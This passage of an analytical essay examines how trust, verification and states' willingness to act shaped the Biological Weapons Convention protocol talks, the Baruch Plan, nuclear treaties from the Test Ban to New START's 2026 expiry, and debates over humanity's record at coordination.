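Revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded the parties in 1994 to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty that would strengthen compliance. The negotiating mandate already reflected the trade-off, calling for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). After six years of talks, the chairman, Tibor Toth, proposed a compromise text in March 2001. In July, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part backed it as the basis for a final agreement. The United States then rejected it, and the negotiations collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

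In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, the American negotiator Mahley (2001) said the United States had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful and complete information, and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that their number and locations kept changing. A chemical weapons inspector can look for a limited number of recognisable plants, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be diverted to weapons work. Inspectors would visit a small and nearly random selection, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

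On this account the protocol belongs in the fourth row of the table, where inspections expose secrets but detect little, and states need more trust than they would without inspections. Supporters of the protocol answered that it did not have to catch every violation. Ward writes that the Clinton administration had shared the doubts about verification but still thought more openness could deter some cheating. If so, the protocol would fall between the third and fourth rows, and the decision would depend on how much the secrets were worth.

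The United States also acted in ways that are hard to explain by technical doubts alone. According to the Arms Control Association, it was the only country at a conference later that year that wanted to end the negotiating group's mandate altogether. It proposed annual meetings instead.

Other governments were less willing than their support for the text suggests. The Acronym Institute reported a suspicion among diplomats that some delegations had endorsed it to "score cheap points", because they expected the United States to reject it. Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway:

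- Russia wanted to presume that any facility holding less than a set quantity of a pathogen was complying, and to exclude evidence from defectors. He suspects that it was protecting an active weapons programme.
- Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks of disease, such as the one at Sverdlovsk.
- China, India, Iran and Pakistan wanted to dismantle export controls on biological equipment.
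- Pakistan wanted states to be able to refuse an investigation on grounds of national security.

Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, so he had a reason to spread the blame. But he cites the delegations' own working papers for many of their demands, which makes his account of what they asked for more reliable than his account of why they asked for it.

The collapse seems to have come more from unwillingness than from distrust among willing states. If Ward is right about Russia, it would have kept its programme even if it had fully trusted the Americans. Many developing countries cared more about access to technology than about inspections, and might have accepted a stronger protocol in return for that access. The United States comes closest to a case of distrust, because it appears to have intended to comply with the ban and doubted that others would. But it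 too decided that the measures proposed to address its distrust were not worth their drawbacks. It might have accepted those drawbacks if the measures had been better at detecting violations.

### Whether agreements need trust at all

Coe and Vaynman argue that with good enough monitoring there is "no need for trust", and that it does not matter whether a rival has hostile aims. This is the case in the last row of the table, where a state that can detect and answer cheating at once loses nothing by holding back first. An article published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences makes a similar point about Russia, which has broken several arms control agreements. American monitoring and the ability to respond in time have helped to stop Russia gaining a clear military advantage.

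Monitoring is useful only to states that want a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, says that analysts should ask why adversaries would negotiate before asking how to enforce an agreement. The biological weapons talks support this view. Delegates spent years on the details of visits and declarations while disagreeing about whether the protocol was meant to prevent weapons or promote trade.

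Sceptics doubt that agreements with adversaries are worth having. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, continues criticism associated with the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book is subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. According to the foreword, Dodge shows that for a century the United States has repeatedly put itself at a disadvantage by expecting other parties to keep their promises. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a strong example, but it is an argument against relying on good faith, which supporters of verification also reject. It would count against verified agreements only if cheating under them usually benefited the cheater, and the Russian violations suggest that it often does not.

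Verification still requires some trust. A state that lets inspectors in has to trust them not to spy for its enemies. Using an international body does not remove this risk, since the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. The state that relies on the inspectors must also trust its own government to act on what they find, which may mean ending a popular treaty over ambiguous evidence.

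Successful monitoring can also leave rivals as suspicious as before. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and building trust over the long term. When states would not benefit from cheating, even hostile ones comply, so compliance is weak evidence of a state's aims. Two rivals could keep a well-monitored agreement for 30 years without either knowing what the other would do if a new technology made cheating easy to hide.

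## The failed attempt to control atomic energy internationally, 1944–1949

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body run every plant that could make bomb material and supervise uranium mining. The United States would give up its own bombs at the end of the process. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested a bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about later technologies. They rely mostly on American evidence because historians have written much less about Soviet decisions.

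### Bohr and the Franck Report

Niels Bohr, who had doubted in 1939 that secrecy about fission could work, raised the problem of controlling atomic weapons with Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, while the bomb was still being built. He set out his case in a July memorandum for Roosevelt. Bohr expected an arms race after the war and thought only international control could prevent it. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. He also called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain who would inspect what, or what would happen to existing plants and weapons.

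Bohr persuaded neither Churchill nor Roosevelt. Churchill thought the bomb could keep the Soviet Union in check, and considered Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he had mainly made Roosevelt think that Bohr might be a security risk. Moscow already knew of the work from its spies, so secrecy protected less than either leader supposed.

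Some of Roosevelt's officials shared part of Bohr's view. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended setting up international inspections and sharing scientific information, but not manufacturing or military details.

In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Leo Szilard, sent the government the Franck Report. The report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb secret for long and that dropping it on Japan without warning would make other countries less willing to trust American proposals for controlling it. It recommended demonstrating the bomb first in an uninhabited place. The report assumed that countries would want an agreement and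 that distrust would be the main obstacle. A panel of four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, then advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

### From Hiroshima to a United Nations commission

Stimson's position changed several times. In late 1944 he wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise its domestic rule in return for atomic information. By September 1945, just before he retired, he had given up on that and proposed a simple covenant under which the Soviet Union would not develop atomic weapons, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. He suggested no safeguards, and some people at the meeting where he presented the idea thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

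On 15 November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that atomic weapons were more destructive than any before them, that no military defence against them could be adequate and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. That month Bush drafted a plan that moved in stages, from sharing basic science to inspections and finally to converting American bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a version to Moscow in December. He left out key passages on the stages, which upset Truman, and had to restore them. Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

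### How the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme was meant to work

The American government still needed a detailed plan. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to write it, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Oppenheimer was the only physicist among them and did much of the drafting. They worked for about seven weeks, and in March 1946 the State Department published the result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

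The consultants unanimously rejected their first idea, which was to ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to enforce the ban. Peaceful and military work on atomic energy share many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to discover what a government intended to do with a lawful plant. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report cites an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The job would be too dreary to attract many able people, and few countries would welcome the inspectors. Even governments that meant to comply might cheat, because suspecting a neighbour of secret work would give them a strong reason to start their own.

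The report proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material for bombs. Any such mine or plant run by a national government would then be illegal, whatever its purpose. As the report points out, inspectors can spot a forbidden operation much more easily than they can catch a lawful one breaking the rules. An inspector who found a secret uranium mine could raise the alarm without having to find out where the ore was going.

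Governments and companies could still do research, make medical isotopes and eventually run power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The Authority would also study atomic explosives, because an agency that knew less than the people it supervised could not tell which new activities were dangerous. Its staff would often visit power stations, mainly to give technical advice, and would notice misuse in the process. The consultants expected large-scale inspection only for raw materials, for which the Authority's geologists would need the right to enter any region.

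The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. If a government seized those on its territory, other countries would know at once and would have plants of their own to use in response. This would have reduced what a state stood to lose by trusting a rival that later cheated.

Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. The report conceded that a country could remove the denaturant with a large effort, and scientists soon questioned how much safety it offered. On 9 April the State Department (1946) said in a press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, had assembled a group of its scientists to examine the question. Zaidi and Dafoe consider effective denaturing a speculative idea that later events have not supported. Without it, national power stations would have held fuel that could be used in bombs,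 and the inspection problem would have returned.

The consultants also argued that nobody could hide an effort that ran all the way from the mine to the bomb. The Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners, but they had no geologists or inspectors inside the Soviet Union. The test therefore shows only that a closed country could hide such an effort from outsiders.

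### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

In March 1946 Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for a plan others had written. On 14 June he told the United Nations commission that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment.

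Baruch's main change was to call for definite penalties for offences such as illegally owning a bomb. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, explains that the consultants had deliberately avoided the subject of punishment so as not to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch also wanted penalties decided by simple majority, as *The Manhattan Project* describes, so that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. He left mining and refining largely to private industry, under the Authority's supervision.

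Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, instead proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months of its taking effect.

| Issue | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns and runs all mines and dangerous plants | The Authority runs dangerous plants and supervises private mining | No international ownership |
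| First major step | The Authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up late, at a date left to negotiation | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Removed for atomic matters | Kept |

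### The dispute over who would go first

The two governments disagreed about the order of the steps even where they agreed on the end result. The consultants had left most of the timetable to negotiation, because it would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether it could work. They did insist that the Authority take control of raw materials first. They reassured American readers that if the plan broke down at any point during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", since it would still have plants on its own soil. In the letter sent with the report, Acheson's committee added that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when the Authority began work.

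These reassurances gave the Soviet Union reasons to object. It would have to show foreigners its uranium deposits, and perhaps its laboratories, while the United States went on making bombs. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the plan allowed the United States to keep making them. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made a similar criticism. He thought the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned what it wanted in the early stages and then withdrawn.

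The Gromyko Plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within months, before it had any reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Splitting a risky exchange into small steps can reduce the trust it requires. Suppose each side would gain 4 from completing the whole exchange, but a side that delivered everything first would lose 6 if the other then delivered nothing. It should go first only if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to deliver. If the two sides instead exchange six matched steps, each risking a loss of 1, the required likelihood falls to 20%.

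Agreement was difficult in 1946 because the two sides had no equivalent concessions to exchange. The United States had bombs, plants and know-how, while the Soviet Union had secrecy and a large army. If the Soviet Union revealed where its mines and laboratories were, it could not make them secret again. The United States would still know how to build bombs after dismantling its own, though it might be vulnerable until it rebuilt them.

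### The vote and the Soviet test

Talks continued through the autumn while both countries went on with their weapons programmes. In October 1946 the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, traces what happened next from papers in Stalin's archive. On 29 October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. In early November he proposed adding "special inspection bodies" to the Soviet position, and Stalin approved two days later. These bodies would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

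In December ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but Holloway's account shows that it was in the commission.) The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. Talks continued, although by mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from them. In November 1948 Soviet diplomats were still drafting instructions that rejected quotas on atomic production unless countries first banned atomic weapons.

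The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

### How long the monopoly would last

American leaders had foreseen the danger in general terms, and in the declaration of November 1945 they stated publicly that the monopoly would end. But they disagreed about when, and the most influential estimate was badly wrong.

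From November 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. Bush and Conant had estimated four years in September 1944, which meant 1948, about a year before the first Soviet test. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report dealt with the disagreement by giving a range of 5 to 20 years, and one set of American war plans assumed that the US monopoly would probably last until 1956.

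Groves thought Soviet industry was too backward for the job. He also believed that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium ore, and claimed in December 1945 that they controlled 97% of world uranium output. The buying was secret, so few people could question an estimate that depended on it. Secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and Szilard from arguing their case widely. Yet Groves supported publishing the Smyth Report on how the Manhattan Project had worked, thinking it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

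Secrecy also kept Americans from knowing their own strength. A military plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. Groves had underestimated Soviet progress, but the public overestimated it. In October 1947 about 60% of people surveyed thought the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity.

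A mistaken forecast of this kind makes restraint seem a bigger sacrifice than it is. Suppose the United States valued each year of monopoly at 1 and avoiding an arms race at 10. To avoid the race, it would readily give up a monopoly it expected to last four years, but not one it expected to last 20.

Better estimates might therefore have made American leaders more flexible, but Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible news of rapid Soviet progress could also have increased support for a preventive war. A better American forecast would not have changed Soviet policy, since Stalin was not relying on the monopoly to last.

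### What Truman and Stalin wanted

Truman was attracted to international control and let his officials prepare a plan, but his commitment was weak. Under public pressure, he had endorsed the principle in late 1945, before Byrnes had asked Moscow for anything in return. By mid-1946 he had decided that concessions would not stop an aggressive Soviet foreign policy, and he lost interest.

Many of Truman's officials had never been keen on international control. American forces were shrinking after the war, and atomic bombs seemed the only way to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. Some officials also expected the bomb to help in diplomacy, although Byrnes had found that it did not make the Soviets easier to deal with. Baruch and his team thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they believed the United States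 would stay ahead for decades without one.

Stalin had less reason to agree. He ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he did not seem to fear atomic weapons or an arms race, and thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces. Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

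Gromyko's first claim describes a failure of inclination, because it implies that Stalin would have built the bomb whatever the United States did. His second concerns what Stalin expected of Truman, which might have kept Stalin from making an agreement even if he had wanted one. Gromyko was a loyal Soviet diplomat looking back after decades of the arms race, so he had reason to present the outcome as inevitable. The crash programme is better evidence of Stalin's inclination, although a frightened government that would have welcomed mutual restraint might also have started one.

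Holloway's documents are ambiguous in the same way. They show that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the wording of Soviet proposals, but Holloway warns against concluding that either man thought an agreement possible or desirable. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan served that purpose.

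### Inspection, espionage and the veto

The conflict between transparency and security that limits arms control in general was severe here. The United States wanted to know what the Soviet Union was building, but Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would weaken the regime's control and locate targets for an attack. The second fear had some basis, since several senior American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

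The Soviet Union also doubted that any inspecting body would be neutral. Skobel'tsyn expected it to be "in reality, probably… American". The vote on Baruch's proposals may explain this doubt, since ten members voted in favour and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

Soviet spying damaged American trust. American officials had known about Soviet atomic espionage since 1943, but the public learned of it in February 1946, when newspapers reported a spy ring in Canada. Groves may have been their source. Support for international control fell among the public and politicians, a month before the Acheson-Lilienthal Report appeared. Historians disagree about how much espionage changed American policy towards the Soviet Union, and quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran were also damaging trust at the time.

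The negotiators spent a great deal of time on the veto, which was probably the least important of the three issues. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, including by war, whatever the Security Council decided. Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann also thought Baruch was wrong to insist on ending the veto. But Baruch had told the American public that this was essential, which left him little room to compromise. If the Soviet Union had given up its veto, a majority friendly to the United States could have authorised its punishment. That would have made an attack more legitimate, even if it added no military force.

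### Whether any offer could have succeeded

Historians disagree about whether the American plan was sincere. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, published as the United States prepared for a second round of strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union, calls it an "early, serious attempt" at control. The historian Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed it as an obvious propaganda ploy. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the American government as if it had a single view. The consultants seem to have believed in their scheme, but Baruch was at best weakly committed to his version, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would get the blame.

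The offer alone could not have proved American good faith to Stalin. A gesture reassures a rival only if a hostile government would be reluctant to make it, and the early stages of the plan carried little risk for the United States. The clearest exception was the release of scientific information. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb. That risk was real, but a government using the talks for propaganda might also have accepted it.

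Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have made a difference. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior role, roughly equal military power on both sides, or leaders far more worried about an arms race. The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom they cite, speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

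Their case that small changes would not have saved the Baruch Plan is strong. If the United States had dropped its demand on the veto, Stalin would still have been building a bomb, and the two sides would still have disagreed about who should go first. Their case that an earlier approach would also have failed is weaker, because most of the evidence comes from 1945 and 1946. When Bohr met Roosevelt, the two countries were allies, nobody had a bomb, and Stalin had not yet ordered his crash programme. Telling Stalin what his spies were already reporting would have done the United States little harm and might have removed one reason for suspicion. But Bohr had no plan for inspection, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory.

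## Nuclear agreements since 1963 and what they show

Between 1963 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict nuclear tests, to stop other countries getting the bomb and to cap their own long-range missiles. Each deal was much narrower than the Baruch Plan of 1946. None put nuclear materials under international ownership or required either country to disarm.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped make these deals possible. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. Messages had also moved dangerously slowly, with Washington taking nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". It required almost no trust, because neither side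 lost anything if the other never used it.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. Fallout was one reason to want a ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test had contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth.

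Atmospheric tests released radioactive debris that aircraft could collect outside the testing country's borders, so its rival could detect them from there. Underground tests were harder to detect because small ones looked like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and had come down to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev offered two or three. He believed an American negotiator had hinted that this would be enough, but the Americans denied it.

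The difference between three and seven inspections would have affected the odds of catching a cheat. Suppose there are 70 suspicious tremors a year and five of them are secret tests. Seven randomly chosen inspections would have a 42% chance of finding at least one test, compared with 20% for three. Seismic data would have helped inspectors choose better than at random. But each inspection would also have taken foreigners into Soviet territory, and Khrushchev suspected they would spy.

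In July 1963 the negotiators avoided the problem of inspections by leaving out underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and provided for no inspections. Leaving out underground tests also avoided a dispute over each side's inclination to stop testing. American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after signing than before.

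The United States and Britain had offered a partial ban very similar to the 1963 treaty in August 1962, two months before the missile crisis, and the Soviet Union had turned it down. That offer needed no inspectors either, so distrust cannot fully explain the refusal. Khrushchev seems to have become more inclined to agree by 1963, and the crisis is one likely reason. The Soviet Union also had less to give up after finishing a large series of atmospheric tests in December 1962, and its quarrel with China made better relations with Washington more attractive.

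### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. China tested a bomb in 1964, and both superpowers worried that other countries, particularly West Germany, would be next.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave the status of nuclear-weapon state to the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. The other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers had to give up little, and they avoided the harder question of their own arsenals by promising to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline.

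The main effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty on countries without nuclear weapons was to help them trust one another. Many would have been content to go without these weapons if their neighbours did too. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The countries have fewer military secrets to lose to an inspector than nuclear-armed countries do, although West Germany and Japan worried about commercial espionage.

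The NPT left fuel plants under national control and relied on inspectors to spot misuse, an arrangement the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had rejected as unworkable in 1946. Their objection had some merit. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places.

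### Limiting what satellites could see

American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, and Soviet satellites soon did the same over the United States. Each side could then count the other's missile silos and submarines under construction without inspectors on the ground. A treaty that relied on satellites therefore gave early warning of cheating but exposed few secrets that the other side wasn't already collecting, so it needed less trust than a treaty with intrusive inspections or one with no verification.

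| Agreement | Main limits on each side | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | No new land-based missile launchers, and a cap on submarine launchers | Satellites and other remote methods |
| SALT II, 1979 (the US Senate never voted on it) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, later 2,250 | The same, with limits on hiding missile test data |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, exchanges of data and on-site inspections |
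| New START, 2010 | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year |

SALT I limited only what satellites could count, which excluded warheads because a photograph of a silo does not show how many are inside the missile. Both countries replaced single-warhead missiles with ones that carried several, and their totals of strategic warheads rose steeply in the decade after the agreement. START I could limit warheads because by then the two governments were willing to allow inspections.

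A separate treaty signed alongside SALT I restricted missile defences. Each side had feared that such defences would let the other attack first and survive retaliation, so restricting them directly eased the security dilemma. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Rivals can also cooperate without limiting their weapons programmes, by helping each other prevent accidents. An accidental or unauthorised launch would endanger both sides, so they should be strongly inclined to help. Yet the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals and not with others. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes this difference to how complex the technology was.

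In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. John McNaughton, an American defence official, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it. Early locks were simple enough that Soviet engineers could build their own from a description, without seeing an American warhead, so the two sides needed very little trust.

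More advanced safety systems are built into the warhead, and engineers can pass on much of the practical knowledge needed to make them work only through long contact. That contact might reveal how each side's weapons are designed. American and Russian weapons scientists still sustained such contact in the 1990s. They had begun building relationships in 1988, when they measured explosions at each other's test sites, and later cooperated on protecting warheads and nuclear material. American contacts with Chinese laboratories were more recent and less extensive, and they broke down in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

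Ding's explanation fits these cases, but the effect of trust between scientists is hard to separate from the effects of money and politics. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on better terms with Washington, which paid for much of the work. American help to Pakistan after 2001 suggests that money alone is not enough. Pakistan accepted equipment and training to guard its arsenal, but it would not let Americans see the sites, and Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable the weapons.

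### The end of New START

Most New START verification stopped long before the treaty ended. Inspections halted in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sharing data, although both Russia and the United States said they were still keeping to the treaty's limits.

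New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not take up the offer. *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, as saying that extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He objected that the treaty did not include China and did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also include Britain and France.

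China has refused to join. Its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times, and experts cited by Fox News expect about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000, not counting retired weapons. A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would not restrict China for years, while a freeze at present numbers would keep its arsenal permanently smaller than theirs. Better inspections would not solve this problem, because it is one of relative gains.

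American and Russian negotiators agreed in February that arms control talks should start as soon as possible. The talks had not started by late September, when the Kremlin said they should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

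Distrust played some part, since Trump said Russia had "grossly violated" New START. But the American government's main complaint was that the treaty covered too little, and the government did not accept a one-year extension of the limits, even though it could have abandoned the extension at any time. That looks more like a lack of inclination than a lack of trust.

Disputes over other issues have disrupted arms control too. Russia justified its suspension of New START in 2023 by accusing the United States of seeking its strategic defeat, and China broke off arms control talks in 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Wilfred Wan, in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, sees little sign that states can separate nuclear issues from their wider rivalry. They sometimes did so during the Cold War. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow in May 1972, weeks after ordering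 the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. But the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the start of those talks by about a year, and the invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance that the Senate would approve SALT II.

### A third failed review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Parties to the NPT normally meet every five years to review it. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, as did those in 2015 and 2022. The parties last agreed on one in 2010, according to *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (Jiji Press, 2026).

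Negotiators had already weakened the text in the hope of getting agreement. Among other things, they removed a finding that Iran had broken its obligations, concern about North Korea's weapons and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on Iran and notes that a single regional issue had also blocked each of the two previous conferences.

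Three failures in a row are weaker evidence that the treaty is collapsing than they seem, because every party must consent to a final document. If each of 190 parties independently had a 1% chance of blocking it, the conference would succeed only about 15% of the time. The treaty also remains in force whether or not the parties agree on a document.

Events outside the treaty's conferences are more worrying. Wan points to the 2025 Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, a defence pact between Saudi Arabia and nuclear-armed Pakistan, and renewed discussion in some countries of acquiring nuclear weapons. If countries start to doubt that their neighbours will stay non-nuclear, the assurance game that the treaty helped to solve could turn back into an arms race.

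### How to read the record

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nine countries have them, far fewer than Kennedy feared. But there have been repeated near misses. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Arsenals remain large despite cuts since the 1980s.

Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *How good is humanity at coordination?*, sets out the resulting dispute as a conversation between a pessimist (himself) and an optimist. It arose among people trying to estimate the risk from AI, but most of the argument is about nuclear weapons. The optimist proposes judging each view by the bets it would have made in 1945. On the most important one, how many nuclear weapons countries would use in war over the next 50 years, the optimist wins. Shlegeris replies that he would have won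 most of the others, such as whether anybody would build a doomsday machine. (The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, meant to allow retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders.)

Shlegeris guesses that he might have given a 30% chance to 50 years without nuclear use. If an optimist had given it 90%, the outcome would favour the optimist by a factor of three. But Shlegeris thinks optimists would have given various reckless acts about a 5% chance, where he would have given 30%. Each one that happened would favour the pessimist by a factor of six, so one such act would outweigh the evidence from the absence of nuclear use.

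This scoring is too generous to the pessimist, because he chose the reckless acts after learning about them. The acts are also not independent, since a government that takes one big risk is likely to take others. The optimist also distrusts dramatic stories from activists. David Manheim replies that the list of bets should include treaties. Someone who bet every year that governments would do nothing to reduce nuclear risk would have lost in the years of the NPT and SALT, and again when South Africa, Libya and several former Soviet republics gave up nuclear weapons or programmes. Another reply suggests that groups coordinate well at first and then get worse at it, which fits the history of New START.

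The years without nuclear use are limited evidence of how high the risk has been. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without nuclear use would have been under 2%, so a risk that high is unlikely. At 1% a year the chance is 44%, and at 0.1% it is 92%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower of these two risks, even though the higher is ten times as large.

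### What survivors can observe

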